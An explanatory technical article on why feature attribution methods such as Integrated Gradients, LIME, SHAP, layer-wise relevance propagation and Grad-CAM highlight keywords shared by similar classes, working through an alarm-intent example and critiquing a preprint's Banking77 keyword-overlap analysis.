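# Why feature attribution highlights keywords shared by similar classes, and what this means for fine-grained classification

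## What feature attribution shows, and the case it handles badly

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a given input by scoring each part of that input (a word in a sentence, a pixel or region in an image) for its effect on the output. For text, the result usually appears as the original sentence with the high-scoring words in a stronger colour. Developers use these highlights to check that a classifier relies on sensible evidence. Feature attribution works less well in fine-grained classification, where a model sorts inputs into many classes, some of which differ only in small details.

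Intent classification is a common case. A voice assistant or a bank's chatbot assigns each short request to one of a fixed list of intents, which may include both set_alarm and query_alarm. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, a preprint posted in December 2025, opens with this pair as an example. For set_alarm, the highlighted words are "set" and "alarm". But people also use those words to ask about their existing alarms, as in "check which alarms I have set", where "check" is the word that marks the request as a query. A highlight on "alarm" identifies a word that is related to the class, but it doesn't show why the classifier chose one alarm intent over the other.

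The preprint claims that attribution methods reliably find words that bear on a class, but tend to find the same words for classes close in meaning. Confusable classes are classes close enough in meaning or appearance that a classifier often mistakes one for the other. A shared keyword, such as "alarm", counts as evidence for two or more confusable classes at once, while a discriminative cue, such as "check", favours one class over a particular similar class. The preprint supports its claim by measuring how many top-scoring words different classes have in common. Its authors had some interest in finding this fault, because they also propose a class-aware scoring method as a remedy. But the same pattern appears in worked examples from older and much more widely used methods, whose authors were not looking for it.

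### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A neural classifier turns an input into one raw score per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier with three intents gives a request logits of 5 for set_alarm, 4.5 for query_alarm and 0 for play_music (invented numbers). Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave them unchanged. The ratio between the two alarm probabilities, about 1.65, depends only on the difference of 0.5 between their logits.

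Training adjusts the model's internal weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, the average over $N$ training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If set_alarm is the correct intent in the example above, the request contributes a loss of 0.48. If the model had given set_alarm a probability of 0.95, the loss would be 0.05. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is 0.48 whether the remaining 0.38 of probability is almost entirely on query_alarm or split evenly between the two wrong intents.

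### Five attribution methods

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes attribution for text, in its most general form, as a function that takes a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number. People often read these numbers causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring word to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one. Methods differ in how they estimate that effect.

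**Integrated Gradients.** The obvious starting point is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that a gradient can be zero for a feature that made all the difference. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the function climbs from 0 to 1, but it flattens at $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and $x$ gets no credit. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a whole path. It takes an input $x$, a model output $F$ (normally the score of one class) and a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal. For images the baseline can be a black picture. For text it is usually a vector of zeros in place of the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that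 represent words inside the network. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the score for $x$ is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For a text model, adding the scores across a word's embedding gives one score per word.

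Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a date or a yes/no. The highlighted words largely matched rules already in common use, such as "how many" for a number. They also included a new trigger phrase, "total number", and a clearly spurious one, the name "charles", which pushed the model towards yes/no. These answer types have mostly separate trigger phrases, so a list of the phrases almost fully explains the decision.

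**LIME.** This method needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, represent a text as a row of ones and zeros, one for each word, according to whether the word is present. LIME deletes random subsets of words, records the probability $f$ that the model gives one class on each damaged copy, and fits a linear model $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$ to the results by minimising

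$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy departs further from the original. The output is a short list of words with their weights $w_g$, positive where the word's presence raises the probability of the class. In one test a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME's highlights fell on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

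That example shows attribution at its most useful, but it has only two classes. With two classes, whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so evidence for atheism is evidence against Christianity. This no longer holds with more classes, where LIME explains each class separately, as Ribeiro and colleagues state in a footnote. In one of their image examples, a network gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar the labels "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME highlighted the fretboard for "electric guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues take this as insight into why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the highlight explains only why the network predicted a guitar, unless something about that particular fretboard looked electric, which the highlight cannot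 show.

**SHAP.** In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) score input features with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output when no feature is known, and adds the features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in expected output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of set_alarm for a two-word request is 0.1 with neither word known, 0.2 with "set" alone, 0.5 with "alarm" alone and 0.9 with both. "Alarm" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so it scores 0.55. "Set" scores 0.25, and the two scores add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of representing missing features, no other additive scoring satisfies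 three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of word subsets doubles with each extra word, so practical versions approximate the average, for instance with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts with the final prediction score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share. Sundararajan and colleagues describe these shares as "discrete gradients", which measure changes over a large step instead of an infinitesimal one. This avoids the problem that ordinary gradients are zero where the function is flat. One drawback they point out is that two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different attributions.

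**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a method for image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which preserve information about where in the picture each pattern occurs. It takes the gradient of one class's logit with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks used in the paper. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

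Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They attribute this to the map's low resolution, so they multiply it by a finer, pixel-level map. The sharper result shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Stripes narrow the choice among cats, but every cat has ears and eyes, so low resolution can only be part of the problem.

### Why P rather than Q?

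Philosophers had described this gap well before anyone tried to explain a neural network. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) draws on Miller's earlier survey of over 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He says perhaps the most important finding is that people who ask for an explanation want to know "Why P rather than Q?", even when they don't mention Q. P is called the fact, and Q the contrast case, or foil. For a classifier, P is the target class and Q is the foil class, and the explanation has to account for the target as opposed to the foil.

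Miller gives the example of an algorithm that correctly labels a picture of a crow. A good attribution highlights the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If someone asks why the label is "crow" and not "magpie", a useful answer would point to a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring, because magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet. The original attribution included colour, but the scores did not distinguish it from the four features the birds share. Miller adds that the fact (here, "crow") and the foil ("magpie") are often closely related. People are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?". If so, people will especially want explanations for classes that are easily confused.

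The philosopher Peter Lipton stated this requirement precisely in 1990 and called it the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Germund Hesslow's example, which Miller also discusses, is a barn fire. Oxygen and dry hay are causes of the fire, but a dropped cigarette explains it, because other barns contain oxygen and dry hay and do not burn. The word "alarm" in an alarm request is like the oxygen, because requests in similar classes contain it too.

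Dennis Temple objected that contrastive questions are not special, because "Why P rather than Q?" is only the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?". His objection has some force for a classifier that outputs a single label, since choosing P already rules out Q. Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question requires a complete account of P and another of not-Q, and the person asking wants neither. His reply applies well to classifiers, because listing all the evidence for crow and all the evidence against magpie would obscure the one item of interest.

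Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, brought the fact and the foil into text classification. They note that "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains well why Elmo drank the water rather than not drinking, but explains poorly why he drank water rather than tea. Choosing the foil is hard in human conversation but easier with a classifier, because the user can name a class or ask for a separate explanation against each one.

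They also argue that LIME and SHAP already have implicit foils. LIME's foil is the whole pool of damaged copies, many of which are not natural language. SHAP's scores account for the difference between the base value and the actual output, so its foil is an average case. On this view, "alarm" gets a high score because deleting it from the request greatly changes the probability of set_alarm. The score correctly explains why the model gives set_alarm this probability rather than the one it would give with words missing, but few users have that question in mind.

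Readers also misread attribution scores. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with words coloured by random importance scores, and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Word length and other irrelevant properties affected the answers, and the crowdworkers rated short words as less important than their colour indicated. This could be a problem in fine-grained tasks, where the word that separates two intents may be very short. Showing the scores as bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

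### Three intent datasets

The experiments in *Hybrid Attribution Priors* use three public datasets of user requests. HWU64 has 64 intents from 18 everyday domains, such as alarms, cooking and transport. Banking77 has 13,083 requests and 77 intents, all from banking, so customers can use words about accounts, cards and payments in nearly every request. CLINC150 is the largest, with 22,500 requests, 150 for each of its 150 intents, across 10 domains.

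*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* compares the average sentence embedding of each class with those of the others. Banking77 and HWU64 contain clusters of very similar classes, while the classes of CLINC150 lie further apart, even though CLINC150 has the most intents. A method that helps by separating confusable classes should therefore help most on Banking77 and HWU64, and least on CLINC150.

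## Why a score for one class credits words that similar classes share

Suppose a voice assistant receives the request "check my alarm" and its classifier correctly labels it query_alarm. For simplicity, assume that each word adds a fixed amount (invented here) to each class's logit, regardless of the other words.

| Word | query_alarm | set_alarm | Every other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 2 | 0 | 0 |
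| my | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alarm | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Logit** | **6** | **4** | **0** |

For the logit of query_alarm, "alarm" scores 4 and "check" scores 2. Because the logit is a plain sum of word effects, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation all give these scores when the baseline is an empty request.

Ranking the words by their contribution to the logit margin reverses the order, with "check" now above "alarm". The logit for query_alarm is 2 higher than the logit for set_alarm, and that margin comes entirely from "check". "Alarm" adds 4 to both logits, so it adds nothing to the margin.

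All the methods' scores are correct, since "alarm" adds 4 to the logit of query_alarm. But the classifier computes that logit without reference to set_alarm, so an attribution of it can't depend on set_alarm either. "Alarm" would still score 4 for query_alarm whether it added 4 to the logit of set_alarm, added nothing or subtracted 4.

This choice of output gets little attention in the literature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and compares methods by five mathematical choices, such as the baseline and how to represent an absent feature. The output to explain is not one of the five. For a classifier with several classes, the survey uses the target class's logit.

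### Probabilities and the number of unrelated classes

Explaining the probability of query_alarm works when there are few classes, because the probability depends on every logit. If the only other class is play_music, query_alarm has a probability of 0.88. Removing "alarm" lowers it by 0.09 to 0.79, and removing "check" lowers it by 0.38 to 0.50, so "check" ranks higher.

Replacing play_music with 75 unrelated classes makes 77 in all, as many as Banking77 has. Query_alarm then starts with a probability of 0.76, which falls by 0.67 without "alarm" and by 0.46 without "check". The shared keyword again gets the higher score, although nothing about the two alarm intents has changed. Each unrelated class has a tiny probability, but without "alarm" the 75 together hold 90% of the total. Query_alarm loses probability to them but remains 7.4 times as probable as set_alarm, the same ratio as with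 "alarm" present. Without "check", the two alarm intents tie at 0.30.

In general, let the shared keyword add $a$ to both similar classes and let the cue add a smaller amount $b$ to the target only. The two falls are equal when the number of unrelated classes is

$$n = \frac{e^{a}(e^{b}-1)}{e^{a}-e^{b}}$$

For "check my alarm", this threshold is about 7.4, so "check" gets more credit than "alarm" until there are eight or more unrelated classes. A stronger cue raises the threshold. If "check" added 3 instead of 2, "alarm" would get more credit only with at least 31 unrelated classes.

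The formula assumes that every unrelated class has a logit of 0, but the result depends on the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over those classes. A trained classifier may push their logits well below those of the alarm intents even when a word is missing. If all 75 had a logit of −3, they would add as much to the sum as 3.7 classes with a logit of 0, and "check" would get more credit than the shared keyword. Having many classes therefore makes the shared keyword more likely to get the larger share of credit, but doesn't guarantee it.

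A result about image heat maps shows what a probability score measures. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, compares Grad-CAM maps of logits with Grad-CAM maps of probabilities, before the step that sets negative values to zero. If $E_k$ is the map for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is that class's probability, the map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

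So the probability map combines comparisons between the target and each other class, giving more weight to more probable classes. The formula follows from the chain rule and also holds for the gradient of a word's effect. In the example with 75 unrelated classes, "alarm" scores 0 in the comparison with set_alarm, which has a probability of 0.10, and 4 in each comparison with the unrelated classes, whose probabilities total 0.14. "Check" scores 2 in every comparison. The totals are 0.43 for "alarm" and 0.37 for "check".

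The blend comes close to the comparison a user wants when the similar class holds nearly all the remaining probability, as it may when a request is ambiguous to the classifier. Cai shows a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog in which the logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly covers the dog as well, while the probability map covers only the cat. The example uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but the number of classes doesn't matter much if "boxer" is the main competitor.

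The score for "alarm" therefore correctly explains why the model favors query_alarm over all the other classes taken together. Most of them have nothing to do with alarms, so the word rules them out. The score doesn't explain why the model favors query_alarm over set_alarm. Switching from logits to probabilities changes how much each rival class counts, but it doesn't let the user choose which rival to compare against.

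### Which output to explain

It is often unclear whether an attribution method explains logits or probabilities (*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, 2024). Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM on logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities (*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, 2023).

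The usual argument for using logits is that probabilities saturate. When the target's probability is close to 1, small changes to the input barely change that probability, so its gradient almost disappears. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) traces this to a factor of $p_c(1-p_c)$ in front of the target logit's gradient. To isolate the factor, the paper sets aside the terms that involve the other classes' logits, which are the terms that compare classes. Without them, the probability gradient would be a rescaled copy of the logit gradient, and "alarm" would score higher than "check" regardless of the number of classes.

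Cai gives an extreme example of saturation, a picture that a network labels "axolotl" with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map doesn't. To fix this, he explains the sum of the logit and the log probability. This keeps the map from vanishing, but it also restores full credit for shared keywords. With play_music as the only unrelated class, the gradient of his combined score is 4.01 for "alarm" and 2.24 for "check", whereas the probability alone gives "check" more credit.

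The experimental evidence on the choice is contradictory:

- On theoretical grounds, Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients.
- *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) agrees about path methods. Its variant of Integrated Gradients scored worse with logits in all nine combinations of three image datasets and three classifiers.
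- *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found the opposite for both types. It trains networks to predict a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image, then checks whether the attributions find the trigger. Methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and path methods did better with logits.

None of these tests involves confusable classes. In the backdoor benchmark, the trigger belongs to one class by design, so an attribution method can get a perfect score by finding evidence for that class, without separating shared evidence from discriminative evidence.

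The benchmark also reports that the difference between explaining logits and probabilities narrows as the number of classes grows. It compares only three datasets, which also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause. But the example "check my alarm" shows the same pattern. The logit score of "alarm" is twice that of "check". Under the gradient of the probability, "alarm" scores 0.04 times as much as "check" with one unrelated class, 1.2 times with 75 and 1.9 times with 1,000. With enough unrelated classes, the predicted class is compared almost entirely with classes that neither word supports, and the probability ranks the words as the logit does. If this holds for real classifiers, explaining probabilities helps least in tasks with the most classes.

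### Shift invariance: a separate problem with logits

Logit attributions have another weakness, which can look like the shared-keyword effect. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from input to input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that for any function $g$ of the input, a network with logits

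$$\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x)$$

makes the same predictions and has the same loss as the original, while the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $g$. A single logit's gradient can therefore take any form without the classifier behaving differently.

If we subtract 4 from every logit of the classifier in the table whenever "alarm" appears, the logits for "check my alarm" become 2, 0 and −4, and the probabilities don't change. But "alarm" now scores 0 for query_alarm and "check" scores 2, so the explanation no longer highlights the shared keyword. If we instead add 10 to every logit whenever "my" appears, "my" becomes the top word for every intent, though it has no effect on any decision.

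*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves the same for class activation maps, the family of image heat maps that includes Grad-CAM. It uses HiResCAM, a variant whose values add up to the class's logit if the final layer is linear and has no constant term. Adding one arbitrary matrix $M$ to the maps of all classes leaves the prediction unchanged (Theorem 3.2). Since $M$ can have a different value at every position, adding it can move the highlight to any part of the image.

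In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, and its probability-based Grad-CAM maps are unchanged. Its logit-based maps, however, highlight the top-left corner for a football, a maze and a dog alike.

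The sign of a feature's contribution is equally unreliable. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that subtracting a large constant from all of a feature's final-layer weights turns its positive contributions negative. Methods that set negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, would then remove that evidence from the map.

### How much of the shared-keyword effect comes from the shift

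Standard training treats a shift common to all classes very differently from a keyword that supports only a few, even though both involve credit that cancels when one compares two classes.

Lerma and Lucas derive the relevant gradient. For a single training example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

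where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities sum to one and so do the $t_k$, so the derivatives sum to zero over the classes. For "check my alarm" with 77 classes, the derivative is −0.243 for query_alarm, +0.102 for set_alarm and about +0.002 for each of the 75 others.

The gradient for a weight in the last layer is this derivative multiplied by the strength of the weight's input feature. A training step on this request therefore raises the weight from "alarm" to query_alarm and lowers its weights to the other 76 classes by the same total amount. Under plain gradient descent, the sum of a feature's weights over all classes stays at its starting value. Weight decay, which is often added to shrink all weights slightly at each step, pulls this sum towards zero. With optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, the increases and decreases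 may not cancel exactly.

Cross-entropy therefore doesn't make the network learn a weight common to all classes. It also doesn't remove one that is already there, so further training wouldn't repair the altered VGG19. But it can produce weights common to a few classes. Training on requests labelled query_alarm or set_alarm lowers the weights from "alarm" to intents such as playing music or booking a taxi, so the word's weights to both alarm intents end up well above the rest.

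In the example, "alarm" adds 8 in total across the classes, or an average of 0.10 per class if there are 77. Subtracting this average from every class removes the shift they share and lowers the score of "alarm" for query_alarm from 4 to 3.90. The same correction leaves "check" at 1.97. With only three classes, the average for "alarm" is 2.67, and the correction leaves both words tied at 1.33. Removing the shared shift can change the ranking when there are few classes, but it does very little when there are many.

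This limits what the remedies for shift invariance can do. One version of Setpal and Liu's method subtracts the average map over all classes, so no shift can change the attribution, but in the 77-class example it would still put "alarm" first. Another version subtracts the map of one chosen rival class, which does address the shared keyword. Oh and Noh keep the trained network and add a second output layer, which they train as separate yes/no classifiers, one per class, so that no shift can cancel between classes. They then draw the heat maps from this second layer.

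Oh and Noh tested their method on two fine-grained datasets, with 200 bird species and 196 car models. They kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how far the predicted class's confidence fell. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, their method reduced the average fall from 46% to 19% on birds and from 30% to 4% on cars. But for the original class activation map on VGG-16, the fall on cars grew from 31% to 44%. Even a clear improvement on this measure is weak evidence that the highlights distinguish similar species, because each yes/no classifier separates one class from all the rest together. For query_alarm, 75 of the 76 negative classes lack the word "alarm", so the word remains excellent evidence for that class. The measure also uses only the predicted class's confidence, so it can't show whether the highlighted region supports a similar class just as well.

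If a logit's gradient can be anything, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that also fits the shared-keyword effect. They read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, which measures how typical an input is of the logit's class. On this reading, the gradient of the logit for query_alarm shows what would make a request more typical of query_alarm, regardless of what other requests look like. It would therefore credit "alarm", even though the word is equally typical of set_alarm.

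To test the idea, the researchers trained image classifiers with an extra term that pulls this implicit density towards the real distribution of the images. The gradients became more structured and predicted the network's behaviour better, while pushing the density away from the data had the opposite effect. With their main setting, the extra term also lowered accuracy on CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%. These experiments used image networks, and whether the same account holds for text is an open question.

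### What each family of methods inherits

Every family of methods is open to both problems when it explains a logit. Explaining a probability removes the shift, but shared keywords can still score highest. The table below shows this with the scores of "alarm" and "check" for the probability of query_alarm. The two gradient methods treat each word's presence as a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

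| Method | One unrelated class: alarm / check | 75 unrelated classes: alarm / check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the word | 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.67 / 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.28 |
| SHAP and LIME | 0.13 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.27 |

A plain gradient reflects only the probabilities at the input. When play_music is the only unrelated class, "alarm" gets almost no credit, because play_music has a probability of just 0.002 and the only close competitor is set_alarm. The gradient of a probability is therefore the most sensitive of these methods to a close competitor, but it shrinks towards zero when the classifier is very confident. Grad-CAM behaves the same way when it explains probabilities.

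The Integrated Gradients path starts from an empty request, where all classes are equally probable. Most of the early rise in query_alarm's probability comes from unrelated classes losing probability. The scores must add up to the whole rise, so "alarm" gets 0.15 even in the three-class case, about 20 times its plain gradient. A more confident final prediction doesn't remove this credit, because the path still passes through the region where unrelated classes have substantial probability.

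Lerma and Lucas argue that Integrated Gradients has to use probabilities. Its inventors required that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Logits break this requirement because shifting every class's logit equally can change the attributions while leaving the probabilities the same. The argument depends on treating the probabilities as the network's real output. Researchers who study the method on logits, as in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, in effect treat networks that differ only by such a shift as computing different functions.

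LIME and SHAP both use copies of the request with some words removed. In many of these copies, "alarm" is missing and the unrelated classes hold most of the probability, so restoring the word greatly raises the probability of the class being explained. Because only two words matter in this example, LIME and SHAP give the same scores if LIME weights every copy equally. LIME's usual, unequal weights would give different scores. LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues described it explains probabilities, so a shift can't affect it. SHAP can explain either probabilities or logits, and with logits it has the same weakness as the gradient.

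**Propagation rules.** Layer-wise relevance propagation and the related DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, normally start from the target's logit, so they give "alarm" its full 4 points. Lerma and Lucas expect the shift to affect these methods too, but they demonstrate it only for Grad-CAM. Several propagation rules also have a more serious defect that affects all classes, not only similar ones.

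### Propagation rules that barely react to the class

A method that credits shared keywords still gives different explanations for different classes. In the example, "alarm" has a logit score of 4 for set_alarm and 0 for play_music, while "check" scores 0 for both. Some propagation rules, by contrast, produce nearly the same map for every class.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined several modified backpropagation methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which replace the ordinary gradient with special rules. On an image containing both a cat and a dog, they used a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles Spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them came to just 0.000371.

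The cause is a rule that passes back only positive contributions. At each layer, it multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

An invented network with two units in every layer shows how quickly this can happen. At each step back, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second. After one step, the first unit below holds 70% of the relevance for one class and 40% for the other. After five steps, it holds 57.2% and 57.0%, so the choice of class has almost no effect on where the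 relevance ends up. In real networks, the choice of class may still change the overall strength of the map, but scaling the map for display removes that difference.

Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image similarity measure where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods' maps also changed little when the researchers replaced the weights of the last layers with random numbers, even though this destroys the network's ability to classify.

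Only DeepLIFT and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation passed. For networks built from linear layers, max-pooling and ReLU, the basic rule equals the gradient multiplied by the input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it failed too when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP don't have this defect, because they use the true gradient or treat the network as a black box.

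A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), accepts that such maps can stay nearly identical after randomisation, but argues that they represent the input information the network uses in its decision rather than scores of the inputs. Under either interpretation, the maps can't show why the network predicted one class rather than another.

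Subtracting the map of a similar class cancels the credit for shared keywords and leaves the credit for words that distinguish the two classes. For the alarm intents, "alarm" cancels and "check" remains. With a class-insensitive rule, the two maps are almost the same, so nearly everything cancels. Sixt and colleagues examined a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that subtracts a map for all the other classes, and concluded that it does not fix the underlying problem.

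They think few people had noticed because most images in the standard datasets show a single object. A map that outlines the object looks right for the correct class, so nobody checks the map for another class. The same could happen with text, where a highlight on "alarm" looks reasonable for any alarm request. Their experiments cover only image networks. They expect positive-only rules to fail on recurrent text networks too, but the one text application they knew of used the basic rule, which avoids this problem. A quick way to test any text classifier is to request the explanation for an unrelated class. If "alarm" is also the top word for play_music, and the other words have much the same scores, the cause is probably the propagation rule or a shift common to all logits, rather than the similarity of the two alarm intents.

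## Keyword overlap and classification errors under standard training

The alarm example shows how a shared keyword can outrank the word that separates two classes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* analyzes Banking77 to examine how often this happens with real requests and whether classifiers make more mistakes where it does.

The researchers passed each request to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, with the correct intent as the output to explain. They scored the words with both LIME and SHAP. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers take this as a sign that both methods favour the same words, which are closely tied to the label. But both methods rely on removing words, so their agreement is weak evidence that they pick the right ones.

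The researchers then collected the words with the highest LIME scores for each class and measured how much the lists overlapped. Many classes had keywords of their own, but some shared a large part of theirs with other classes. To compare this overlap with classification errors, the researchers trained a classifier in the standard way, with cross-entropy alone, and took the 15 classes with the most misclassified requests. Most of the errors in these classes were between pairs of classes with high keyword overlap.

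According to the preprint, LIME scores don't address the errors of standard training, and training a classifier to match them could make the confusion worse. In its experiments, however, training on LIME scores raised accuracy on Banking77.

### Limits of the overlap measurement

The preprint does not give a formula for the overlap or the number of keywords per class, and the overlap depends on that number. For example, if the top words are, in order, "alarm" and "check" for query_alarm, and "alarm" and "set" for set_alarm, one-word lists are identical, while two-word lists share half their words.

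Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, define the opposite quantity, the average share of a class's keywords that no other class has:

$$\mathrm{Dist} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{|K_c \setminus K_{\neg c}|}{|K_c|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of classes, $K_c$ is the keyword list of class $c$, and $K_{\neg c}$ contains the keywords of all other classes. The two-word alarm lists would score 0.5. Lists of 100 keywords scored 0.83 on eight broad types of web text, such as opinion pieces and how-to pages.

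Rönnqvist and colleagues had to train the same kind of classifier 100 times on different random splits of the data to get those lists, because Integrated Gradients gave very different keywords from run to run. For informational descriptions, the ten words with the highest average scores included "lollies", "verdant" and "gerald", and none of the ten appeared in more than three runs. The first word that recurred reliably, "abstract", ranked 45th. The preprint's LIME scores come from a language model with fixed weights, so retraining can't change them, although LIME's random deletions add some noise. A word that scores highly by chance rarely appears in two classes' lists, so this kind of noise would tend to hide overlap between classes rather than create it.

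A more serious limit is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the word scores, while a separately trained classifier made the errors (the preprint's experiments use RoBERTa-Base, a much smaller language model). The analysis therefore can't show that the classifier relied on shared keywords when it made its mistakes.

The way the researchers queried Llama may also have favoured shared keywords. The preprint describes listing the intents in the prompt as part of its own scoring method, so the prompts used for LIME apparently had no list. The correct label would then have competed with every other text the model could have produced, almost none of it about bank cards. This resembles the earlier example with many unrelated classes, where "alarm" scored higher than "check". Many Banking77 labels, such as card_arrival and card_not_working, also contain the shared word, so "card" in a request may make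 any label that contains it more probable, whatever the customer wants.

The choice of 15 classes also leaves open whether some of the remaining 62 overlap just as much but cause few errors, which would make overlap a poor predictor of confusion. The preprint doesn't report what share of Banking77's 2,926 possible intent pairs counts as high-overlap, so readers can't calculate how many errors would fall among those pairs by chance. Since only some classes overlap heavily, few errors would probably fall among them by chance, so the association is probably real, but its strength is unknown.

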